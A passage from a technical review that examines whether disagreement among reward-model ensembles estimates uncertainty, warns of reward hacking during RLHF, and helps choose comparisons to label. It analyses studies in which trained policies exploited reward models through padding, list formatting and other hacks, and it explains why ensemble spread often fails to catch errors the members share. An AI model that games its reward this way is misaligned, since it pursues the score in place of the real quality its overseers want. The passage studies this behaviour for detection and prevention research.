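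The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of design. The Bayesian head and the MLP heads, which leave the backbone frozen, did much better on a Skywork reward model than on a general Qwen3 model. The LoRA adapters and the dropout design, whose training can change the embedding, did better than both of those designs when all started from Qwen3. *RewardUQ* concludes that much earlier work started from general models and could have benefited from starting with a reward model.

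That advice is sound for accuracy but less informative about spread. The Skywork backbones raised both the share of correct predictions and the share that were correct and confident. As the table shows, greater accuracy can raise the ranking score without a better spread. Measuring how much the spread itself improved would require comparing models of equal accuracy.

Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As size increased, the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. EBCE also jumped sharply for the MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so their bounds were less reliable. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models can make the heads overfit. But the jump occurred at one size in one model family, and the study doesn't report variation between seeds, so it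 could be due to chance.

The designs differed little in calibration. In the two cases that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, every design had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. The smaller model mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, which makes it easier to get a low calibration error.

### Designs and scales that the study could not compare

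*RewardUQ* included neither full fine-tuned copies nor bootstrapped ensembles, so it can't show whether designs that need less compute lose any of the information in a full ensemble's spread. It tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of their compute requirements, so for larger models it compares only MLP heads and the Bayesian head.

The dropout design uses the implicit reward of a DPO policy, while the other three designs train a reward head. If it does better or worse than they do, the reason could be the dropout or the DPO training. Testing a version with dropout before an ordinary reward head would separate the two effects.

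The designs also differed in their number of members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K normally distributed scores as √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five members. By the same formula, it is 53% for the eight adapters and 32% for the 20 heads or dropout masks. Where the adapters do worse, more members could remove some of their disadvantage.

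*RewardUQ* set β to 2 for the MLP heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head, and gives no value for the adapters. The designs' spreads have different natural scales, so different values can be reasonable. But a fair comparison would choose every β by the same procedure, and *RewardUQ* doesn't explain how it chose these.

If both spreads were on the right scale, "confident" would mean very different things at β = 2 and β = 0.5. Suppose the errors in two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of u. The margin between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.41u. With β = 2, the intervals separate when the margin exceeds 4u, or 2.8 of its standard deviations. With β = 0.5, they separate when it exceeds u, or 0.7 standard deviations. An error at least that large in the wrong direction has a probability of 0.2% in the first case and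 24% in the second.

A scale that is right for the spread between members may be wrong for the error of their mean, because the ratio between the two depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. This follows from the formula that Afrin and Shihab use.

### Two intervals for one comparison

The bounds are also flawed because they treat the two responses separately. The lower bound combines a low score for A with a high score for B, even if no member produces both scores. Suppose one member scores A and B at 7 and 6, and another scores them at 2 and 1. Both score A one point higher than B, but each response has a spread of 3.5, so with β = 2 the bounds are practically 0% and 100%.

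How much this matters depends on how strongly the members' errors on the two responses are correlated. If centring were exact, the two spreads would add up to the spread of the margin, and the separate intervals would be no wider than necessary. In the reward models that Banerjee and colleagues measured in 2024, the sum of the two spreads was about 2.7 times the spread of the margin on chat prompts and 14 times on reasoning prompts, assuming both responses had the same spread.

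*RewardUQ* used a centring penalty for the MLP heads and adapters, but its search set the penalty to zero for the MLP heads on three of the six Qwen3 sizes. The Bayesian head has no such penalty, and its formula can give both responses a large spread because of features they share. The head's smaller β may compensate for this on average, but no single β can correct both a threefold excess on some prompts and a fourteenfold excess on others.

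The remedy for an ensemble is to use the spread of the margins instead. For the Bayesian head, the developer replaces the single embedding in the formula with the difference between the two embeddings. The Bayesian head might gain most from this change because it has no centring penalty, though only a new test could confirm that. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) instead uses a pairwise reward model, whose uncertainty applies directly to the comparison.

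### What the margin already reveals

Predictions with larger margins tend to be right more often, even when their spread is the same. Suppose every response had a spread of 0.25. With β = 2, a prediction would count as confident whenever its margin exceeded 1. In a well-calibrated model, such predictions are right at least 73% of the time, so the confident group would be more accurate than the rest. The spread would add nothing, since a developer could set the same threshold on the margin of a single reward model.

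*RewardUQ* has no baseline with a constant spread, so its ranking score measures the combined performance of score, spread and β, but not how much a design's spread contributes to it.

The same difficulty affects an otherwise encouraging result from October 2026. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of the data with different seeds, using a synthetic oracle as the source of true preferences. For each comparison, it measured the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, which doesn't increase when a member raises or lowers both responses' scores by the same amount. Across ten equal groups of comparisons sorted by variance, the ensemble's accuracy was 92.0% in the lowest-variance group and 59.4% in the highest.

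This pattern is much clearer than the correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 between spread and error that Gleave and Irving reported in 2022, although the two measures are not directly comparable. But the variance of a probability depends partly on how close the probability is to 50%. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, so the same disagreement about the margin changes the probability about five times as much at a margin of 0 as at 3. Comparisons near 50% would therefore tend to have the highest variance and the lowest accuracy even if the members disagreed equally about every margin.

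Formenti and colleagues describe the link between disagreement and error as heuristic, because members can agree on a wrong answer or disagree while their average is right. Their experiments were small, and they didn't test whether seeds, separate data or another design gave the most informative spread.

### Model errors and noisy labels

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as wrong whenever it contradicts the label, even if raters would be divided on the pair.

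Consider two pairs. Raters split evenly on the first, and the model predicts 50%. On the second, 95% of raters prefer A, but the model gives A only 65%. The expected squared error is the variance of the label plus the squared gap between the model and the raters:

| Pair | Label noise | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, model predicts 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
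| 95% prefer A, model predicts 65% | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.1375 |

A developer who wants to avoid contradicting individual raters has more reason to distrust the first prediction, while one looking for the model's own mistakes has reason to distrust only the second. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) call the part of the error caused by the model *regret*. They prove that when both total error and regret matter, the best way to rank inputs is by a weighted sum of label noise and regret, with regret weighted at least as heavily as noise.

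One study compared fourteen uncertainty methods on datasets with repeated human labels, including image datasets. The methods ranked differently depending on whether the task was detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing examples to label, avoiding total error or avoiding regret. Some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another, and each task's ranking was stable across seeds. The experiments did not use reward models, but they suggest that a design needs a separate test for each use.

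Pan and colleagues ran a test closer to reward modeling. They trained models to predict numerical ratings of responses, kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and measured the error on that half. They compared their own method with dropout, deep ensembles and packed ensembles, which fit several narrower networks into one. The next table gives the mean squared error for dropout and the two kinds of ensemble, followed in brackets by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The first row uses a model without uncertainty estimates and a random half of the responses.

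| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| MC dropout | 0.437 (0.369) | 0.949 (0.607) | 0.073 (0.863) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| Packed ensemble | 0.476 (0.462) | 0.491 (0.710) | 0.103 (0.905) |

The deep ensemble has a slightly lower squared error than dropout on HelpSteer and a much lower one on UltraFeedback, while dropout has the lowest on PKU-SafeRLHF. The packed ensemble has the best R² on every dataset, followed by the deep ensemble and then dropout.

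The two measures disagree because each method keeps different responses. Dividing the squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the true ratings in the half that a method kept. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this variance is about 1.15 for the random half and 0.53 for dropout. Dropout therefore achieved its low error partly by keeping responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Each method also makes its own predictions, so the comparison reflects the accuracy of the models as well as the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

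The deep ensemble may not have consisted of full copies. Pan and colleagues used an already trained Llama 3 reward model with an MLP head and allowed up to 600 passes over the data, with batches of up to 2,048 examples. This suggests that they trained only the heads, in which case the table compares different kinds of heads on one backbone. Their own method had the lowest error and highest R² on every dataset. It predicts the range of likely ratings, including noise from raters, so it suits a test that counts such noise as error.

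The only comparisons that include full copies come from outside reward modeling. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested several designs on image classification with pretrained backbones. Deep ensembles, which use full copies, were more accurate than a single model and well calibrated on most datasets, but not on Oxford Pets. LoRA adapters had the best accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-100, the largest dataset. MC dropout was often less accurate than a single model without dropout. Full copies evidently aren't always better than adapters, but these tests measure the quality of the averaged predictions, and a design with good averages can still have an uninformative spread.

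### An experiment that could rank the designs

No later work repeats *RewardUQ*'s comparison with the missing designs included. Hahami and colleagues recommend either a deep ensemble or a Bayesian last layer, but their paper is theoretical. They add that a spread is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, and that its scale becomes essential when the size of the penalty is derived from theory rather than tuned.

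A decisive experiment would use the same comparisons and backbone for every design and the same number of members in every ensemble. It would include full copies, with and without bootstrapping, and put dropout before an ordinary reward head. Each design would be trained from both a general language model and a finished reward model, because *RewardUQ* found that the designs rank differently depending on the starting model. Each ensemble would also be repeated with new seeds, to test whether the designs differ by more than repeated runs of the same design do.

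Each test comparison would need several human votes, so that researchers could separate the model's errors from disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses three such datasets, which average about 3.5 to 7.6 votes per comparison. It trains an ensemble of eight reward models so that the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The spread of such an ensemble is meant to represent disagreement among people, so it could be large where the model makes no error.

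A few votes give only a rough estimate of what raters prefer. With four votes on an evenly divided pair, the observed share has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The researchers can correct for this on average. If a model predicts p and a share q of n voters prefer A, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is

(p − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

For a prediction of 0.55 and three votes out of four, this gives 0.04 − 0.0625 = −0.0225. A true squared gap can't be negative, but the noise in these single-pair estimates averages out over thousands of pairs.

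The researchers would then compare pairs with similar average margins and response lengths. If the pairs with more spread still had larger gaps, the spread would provide information that a single reward model's score does not. This test would measure the spread of the margin directly and need no β, because it uses only the ranking. It should include both ordinary responses and responses from an optimized policy, as errors in the embedding may matter more for the latter. Full copies should do better if embedding errors dominate, but the Bayesian linear head could do just as well if most errors come from having too few comparisons to train the head.

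## Whether disagreement warns of reward hacking

A spread that ranks ordinary comparisons well may still fail during optimization, because optimizing for high scores leads the policy to responses that the reward model overrates. The average spread might rise during training as reward hacking sets in, which would be a signal to stop. The spread might also be larger for hacked responses than for others, which would let a penalty remove them. There is reasonable evidence that the average rises, but much less that the spread distinguishes hacked responses from others.

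### Disagreement grows as the policy moves

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between their 44-million-parameter reward models while PPO trained the policy. When PPO optimized the mean reward of models trained on clean labels, the variance started small and almost tripled. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. The standard deviation grew by factors of about 1.7 and 1.6, respectively.

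When PPO instead optimized the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, again with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that optimizing the mean alone lets the policy exploit any member that overrates a response, and that the penalty prevents this. They may be right, but penalizing the variance keeps it low whether or not the penalty stops the hacking. Without a KL penalty, their variance-penalized runs still overoptimized to some extent, so true quality can fall while the variance barely changes. A developer who includes the variance in the reward can therefore no longer use it as an independent warning of reward hacking.

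One remedy is to keep some reward models out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a similar setup from 2022, in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, optimized a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this gap may understate the hacking, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

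Variance can also rise without hacking. Suppose three members rank responses perfectly but use slightly different scales, multiplying true quality by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their standard deviation is 0.1 at a quality of 1 and 0.2 at a quality of 2, so the variance quadruples because the responses got better. Some of the growth in variance that Coste and colleagues measured could have this harmless cause.

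Comparing rankings instead of raw rewards avoids the problem of scale. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially under weak KL penalties, and was lower between models with different pretraining.

This is better evidence, but the correlation between two reward models can fall even if neither becomes less accurate. This can happen when a policy's summaries become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to rank. If the variance of true quality is four times the variance of each model's error, two models with independent errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5.

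### When selection favours uncertain responses

Whether overrated responses tend to have a large spread depends on how the errors vary. Suppose that each score is true quality plus normally distributed noise, as in the simple account by Gao and colleagues, and also that the noise has the same variance for every member and every response. The error of the members' mean is then statistically independent of their deviations from that mean. Choosing the response with the highest mean selects for a large error, but the expected spread of the chosen response is the same as for any other, so the spread gives no warning even if the members' errors are uncorrelated.

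The spread can rise only if some responses are harder to score than others. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each of five members makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the responses and 3 on the other half. About 92% of the responses whose mean score is more than 3 points above average then come from the half with larger errors. The variance between members averages 5 across all responses and about 8.4 among these high-scoring responses, or 1.7 times as much.

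This could explain the growth that Coste and colleagues observed. Penalizing the spread would then help, because it would lower the reward for the responses that the ensemble scores least reliably.

### Five hacks that ensembles did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for reward hacks by comparing the outputs of trained policies with those of the starting policy and with the preference data. They used 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining. For each task, they trained one policy against the ensemble's mean reward and a separate policy against each member, and tracked five features of the outputs.

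| Task | Change during training | Size of the change with the ensemble | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | More answers in list format | To about 50% of outputs | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| TL;DR | Longer summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR | More copying from the post | Longest text in common doubled | Slight preference for copying |
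| XSum/NLI | Shorter summaries | Rapid fall | Not applicable |
| XSum/NLI | Fewer numbers | Rapid fall | Not applicable |

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles fail here because every member gives higher scores to answers with these features. Their evidence is mostly indirect. They show that policies trained against different members drifted in the same direction, but they don't plot the spread of the members' scores on the hacked outputs. They give one real example in which every member scores a wordy reply above average even though it doesn't answer the user. In another example, the ensemble corrects a member that overrates an off-topic reply.

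The spread in scores might have given some warning of one of the five hacks, list format. That format reached about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members, so the other two may have valued lists less. But a policy can also fail to discover a feature that its reward model would have rewarded. The two TL;DR hacks may be one, since a summary that is twice as long will usually share more text with the post.

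The factuality results may not involve any error by the reward models. They score whether the article supports the summary, and a short summary without figures is easy to support. Even a perfectly accurate model of factual support would give it a high score. The problem is that the reward covers only factual support, so disagreement among these models cannot reveal that a summary leaves out too much.

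If the spread identified hacked responses, subtracting it should help most where hacking is worst. Eisenstein and colleagues' 220-million-parameter reward models provide a test, because policies trained against them with the weakest KL penalties clearly overoptimized. The next table gives T5-XXL's scores for those policies.

| Task and KL penalty | Ensemble | Mean | Mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 0.025 | Fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.24 |
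| Helpfulness, 0.025 | Pretraining | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| TL;DR, 0.01 | Fine-tuning | −1.31 | −1.19 |
| TL;DR, 0.01 | Pretraining | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Subtracting one standard deviation helped the fine-tuning ensembles a little and made the pretraining ensembles worse. The differences have no error bars, and another penalty weight might have done better. Still, penalizing disagreement worked less well for the pretraining ensembles, whose members disagreed more. Perhaps much of the extra disagreement between separately pretrained models concerns harmless differences between responses, while the hacks exploit what the models have in common.

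### How shared errors escape the spread

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons can learn the same misleading feature, such as the raters' slight preference for length, and apply it to summaries longer than any the raters saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the problem, treats reward hacking as making decisions with a misspecified model, and notes that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimization will reach. If all the members are misspecified in the same way, they will agree on the wrong reward, and their disagreement will not warn of reward hacking.

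Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from the boundary, into regions where the ensemble members may all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. The researchers suspect that MC dropout and epistemic networks could fail in the same way, because neither accounts for how far a response is from the training data.

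The earlier formula for correlated errors shows what this does to the warning. Let s² be the mean squared error of one member, so that it includes any tendency to overrate all hacked responses, and let ρ be the share of s² that two members have in common on average. With K members,

squared error left after averaging = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

expected squared spread = s² · (1 − ρ).

The second line has no K because the spread here divides by K − 1. Optimization can change both s² and ρ. The next table uses five members and invented values.

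| Responses | s² | ρ | Squared error of the mean | Expected squared spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the starting policy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Larger errors, equally shared | 4 | 0.3 | 1.76 | 2.80 |
| Larger errors, more of them shared | 4 | 0.825 | 3.44 | 0.70 |
| Larger errors, nearly all shared | 4 | 0.95 | 3.84 | 0.20 |

The spread is a good warning in the second row, where it grows in step with the error. In the third row it doesn't change while the error grows almost eightfold, and in the last row it falls. Even when the spread rises, it can understate how much the error has grown. If the squared spread triples while ρ stays at 0.3, the error of the mean triples too, but if ρ also doubles to 0.6, the error grows about eightfold. Afrin and Shihab interpret the existing studies similarly, saying that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee that the errors optimization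 reaches will differ.

A growing spread and an unstoppable hack can also occur together. Suppose that member k overrates a summary by (b + cₖ) · L, where L is its extra length in hundreds of words, b is the bias that all the members share, and cₖ varies between members around zero with a standard deviation of v. The error of the mean is about b · L and the spread about v · L, so both grow as the summary gets longer. Subtracting λ standard deviations gives the policy a net bonus for length of

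(b − λv) · L.

With b = 0.5 and v = 0.05, padding still pays unless λ is greater than 10. Subtracting λ times the variance does set a limit, because the variance grows with L², but the reward from padding peaks only at

L = b / (2λv²),

which is 20,000 extra words for λ = 0.5. If the members disagreed more about length, with v = 0.5, the peak would come at 200 extra words. The shared fraction ρ is 0.99 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

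This may partly explain why the two 2023 studies differ. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the ensemble members were less likely to all learn a preference that the gold model would score poorly. With human labels, every member can learn a preference like that, and a penalty of ordinary strength may be far too weak to counter it. The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the labels, because neither group measured ρ on the responses its policies found.

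### A 2026 test with bootstrapped reward models

Experiments with more recent models have not resolved the dispute. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from Qwen3-1.7B on bootstrapped samples of UltraFeedback, each with its own adapter. To test whether a cautious first stage of training makes later reinforcement learning safer, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three strengths of the penalty that keeps it near its starting model, then optimized each version against the ensemble's mean score. The prompts in this second stage were grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, so true performance could be checked against exact answers.

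They measured damage by dividing the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and adding up the positive differences over the run.

| DPO penalty | Damage | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage and spread rise together, as a developer would hope, but the spread rises much less. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the damage grows 4.7 times and the spread by 16%. Between the last two rows, the damage more than triples while the spread grows by 3%, which few developers would notice.

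Even the matching order is weak evidence. Three values fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so a rank test on three conditions can't support the significance that Sahoo and colleagues report. The correlation between spread and damage within each run would be more useful, but they describe it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

The damage measure looks unreliable. The gap was negative for most of the training, and in the run with the weakest DPO penalty it swung to about −3 million. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that relative accuracy rose above relative reward, although they interpret it as the reward overestimating performance. The huge values probably arose because accuracy started at zero, which makes the formula divide by a constant of about 0.0000001 and would turn an accuracy of 36% into about 3 million. If so, every step with a correct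 answer counted as free of damage, and the low total for this run is weak evidence about hacking.

The ensemble members disagreed more about responses from the more conservative policies, even though these were slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data (a cosine distance of about 0.163, against 0.175 for the less conservative policies). Disagreement evidently reflects more than distance from familiar text. However, the reward models were trained on general chat preferences and were scoring maths solutions, so all the responses may have been fairly unfamiliar.

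### Prediction intervals in place of members

Pan and colleagues argue that ensembles are too computationally demanding for reinforcement learning with large models, and instead use a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the ratings, such as the value below which 10% of the ratings for similar responses should fall. The median is the score, and the width of an interval between two quantiles is the uncertainty. They adjust how many quantiles the interval spans until it covers 90% of the ratings in held-out data.

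They illustrate the purpose with a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer a score of 8 and a padded answer full of bold type and buzzwords a score of 20. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score of 9 and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the concise answer gets a training signal of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66.

Their method shrinks the signal for uncertain responses. It multiplies each one by

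S / (S + Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the noise variance that the interval implies for response i, and S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise. It also divides by the square root of S instead of the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose that the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's signal then drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good answer's signal goes from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean, which the padded answer has inflated. The method limits how strongly the policy learns from the doubtful response without correcting what that response does to the others.

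This also depends on the padded answer getting a wide interval. If the ratings consistently favoured long answers, the model could predict a high, narrow interval for the padded answer, and the weighting would have no effect. The 90% guarantee doesn't rule this out. If padded answers make up 1% of the held-out data, the intervals can miss every one of them and still reach 90% by covering 91% of the rest. If half of the policy's outputs were then padded, coverage would fall to about 45%.

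Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report only offline results on existing rated responses and leave the evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work. Their results therefore support using intervals to identify accurate predictions among ordinary responses, and the claim about reward hacking still needs to be tested.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides another alternative to ensembles, a diagnostic for monitoring reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It is meant to guide tuning and early stopping, so it could serve as a baseline to compare with an ensemble's average spread.

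### Discounting uncertain rewards outside language

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports reductions in hacking of up to 93.6%, but in a setting quite unlike language models. Most of the experiments use small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. A trap square gives a reward of 4 but counts against the agent's true objective, while the goal gives 10. The agent keeps five estimates of the long-run value of each move, and the method divides their mean by 1 plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The uncertainty combines the spread of the five estimates with the disagreement among three simulated annotators.

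On the smallest grid, Singha removed parts of the method in turn and counted visits to the trap:

| Version | Visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Spread measured but not used | 14.8 |
| Discount based on annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount based on spread only | 4 |
| Discount based on both | 0 |

The spread of the estimates was more useful than the annotators' disagreement, which is encouraging. But the trap gives a reward of 4 on every visit, so the five estimates should come to agree about it as the agent gains experience. Their spread reflects how little the agent has explored and doesn't indicate that the reward is a mistake. A reward-model ensemble in ordinary reinforcement learning is usually frozen, so its members don't learn from what the policy tries.

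The annotators disagree at the trap because Singha programmed one of the three to give erratic rewards there. In TL;DR, the raters' slight preference for longer summaries was part of the problem. Singha acknowledges that an ensemble can reach "spurious agreement" on a misleading reward and presents the annotators as the safeguard, but annotators can only help where they disagree.

Dividing a reward model's score by its uncertainty would also be risky. A score of −2 becomes −1 when the divisor is 2, so uncertainty makes a bad response look better. Singha's guarantee that more uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values, but scores trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point and can be negative.

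Some of Singha's figures are also inconsistent. For the full method, Singha reports an average observed return of 9.1 and an average true return of −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but gives the gap as 3.2. Singha also tested the method on two simulated movement tasks. On Walker2d, its return stayed near a reference policy's level of about 110, while other algorithms' returns reached about 350, which Singha takes as a sign that they exploited the simulator. On Hopper, the other algorithms only drifted gradually away from the intended behaviour. None of these experiments involves a language model or a reward model trained on comparisons of text, so they support acting on uncertainty in general but don't show which reward-model ensemble would give a useful warning.

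### Designs that still need a test

Several designs have no published curve of spread against true quality in the experiments covered here. Eisenstein and colleagues only conjecture that MC dropout would share the ensembles' failure. *RewardUQ* tests MLP heads on a frozen backbone, but only on fixed benchmark responses. Ahmed and colleagues optimized the minimum of three linear heads and tracked the gold score. Their results show that the rule helped, but not whether the heads disagreed about the responses they scored too highly. The evidence is somewhat better for adapters, because Zhai and colleagues tracked their spread during reinforcement learning. The Laplace method has a best-of-n test with a very small reward model.

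For ensembles that mix model families, the only reinforcement learning result is the maths experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, who averaged their evaluators' rewards. This gap is unfortunate because disagreement can miss an error that the members share, and members from different families have the best chance of not sharing one, unless it comes from the comparisons. There is a similar gap for pretraining ensembles. Averaging their members' scores failed to stop the five hacks, but nobody has shown how much those scores differed for the hacked outputs.

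A developer could fill much of this gap without any reinforcement learning. The developer would take ordinary responses, turn some into lists, pad others with empty sentences, and have every ensemble member score each original and its altered version. If five members prefer the padded version by 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.2 points, the average margin is 1.1 and the standard deviation is only 0.16, so no reasonable penalty would stop the padding. If the margins are 2.9, −0.2, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, the average is still 1.1 but the standard deviation is 1.30, so subtracting one standard deviation is enough to cancel the gain from padding. This test covers only hacks the developer has already thought of, but it would at least show which designs disagree about those.

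## Whether disagreement picks better comparisons to label

Disagreement among ensemble members can also help a developer decide which comparisons to send to raters. Errors that all the members share do less harm here than in reinforcement learning, where they can mislead the whole policy. A rater still supplies each label, so a badly chosen pair wastes only one label. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing comparisons this way in 2022, but since 2024 several groups have reported that ensembles of MLP heads reduced the number of labels by between a third and nine tenths.

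### The most disputed pair or the strongest contenders

An *acquisition rule* decides which pair raters see next. One rule has each member predict the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other, and picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. Christiano and colleagues used a version of it in 2017, and Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call it *infomax*. A close relative, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), replaces the variance with

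H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probability),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the rater's choice in bits. If two members both predict 50%, the result is 0. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.53 bits.

Infomax can spend labels on responses that nobody would want. *Double Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a member at random and taking its favourite response, then drawing further members until one has a different favourite. Suppose three heads score four responses to a prompt:

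| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Response B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Response C | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Response D | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The heads give C an 88%, 12% and 50% chance of beating D. These probabilities have a variance of 0.145, compared with 0.037 for A and B, so Infomax picks C and D. But every head ranks C and D below the other two, so labeling C and D won't help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, the only responses that any head ranks first.

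Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They take the response that a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest and pair it with the response whose predicted chance of beating it varies most between members. In the example, this rule also picks A and B.

### Why a prediction near 50% is a poor guide

Uncertainty sampling, the rule that favours predictions near 50%, needs no ensemble, but it measures total uncertainty, including disagreement among the raters.

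Suppose a model estimates the share of raters who prefer one kind of response to another, and starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. After one vote each way, its estimate is 50%, and the next vote moves it to 60% or 40%. After 50 votes each way, the estimate is also 50%, but the next vote moves it by only about half a percentage point. Uncertainty sampling treats these cases as equally good choices, although the next label moves the estimate about 20 times as far in the first. The epistemic variance is 0.05 in the first case and 0.0024 in the second, so it does distinguish them.

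Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested their acquisition rule on human labels, once with only the epistemic part of the uncertainty and once with the total. The epistemic version did much better. Nothing else in the rule changed, so this is good evidence that disagreement between heads contains information that their average prediction lacks.

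### Many labels for the same prompt

Disagreement alone was not enough, though. Melo and colleagues used the same TL;DR pool of 92,858 comparisons as Gleave and Irving. They froze a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained an ensemble of MLP heads, each with hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units, on its embeddings. In every round they chose 320 comparisons, revealed the labels and retrained the heads from scratch, until they had about 24,000 labels. They judged the heads by the probability assigned to raters' choices on held-out comparisons.

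BALD did no better than random selection on TL;DR because it kept choosing the same prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and one batch contained some prompts more than ten times.

This happens because BALD scores each pair as if it were the only one to be labeled. If a pair has a high score, so do other pairs that resemble it, although labeling one would reduce the uncertainty about the rest. Suppose, for example, that labels are numerical and the heads' variance on a pair equals the noise variance. Then n labels for that pair give ½ · log₂(1 + n) bits of information. One label gives 0.5 bits and ten give 1.73, but the sum of ten separate scores is 5 bits.

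To prevent this, Melo and colleagues add a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of

BALD score + β · (log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d).

D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its 13th-nearest neighbour, so isolated prompts start with a larger bonus. n(x) is the number of chosen prompts in that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With d = 1, as they set it, the first chosen neighbour lowers the bonus by β, the second by β/2 and the third by β/3. This update needs no new labels, so it can spread out the choices within a single batch.

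BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on TL;DR and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the heads had not trained on. BALD alone also beat random selection on the news summaries. Removing either the BALD disagreement score or the diversity bonus from BAL-PM made the results worse.

The 33% saving, from 24,000 labels to 16,000, excludes the validation set that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. That set had 33,083 labeled comparisons, more than BAL-PM selected in total, and a developer would have to pay for them too. Including them reduces the saving to 14%, though a smaller validation set might work nearly as well. The comparison with random selection is still fair because random selection used the same validation set.

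### Choosing among newly written responses

Savings are larger in experiments where a language model writes several responses to each prompt and the acquisition rule picks two of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, so the rule chose from 4,950 possible pairs.

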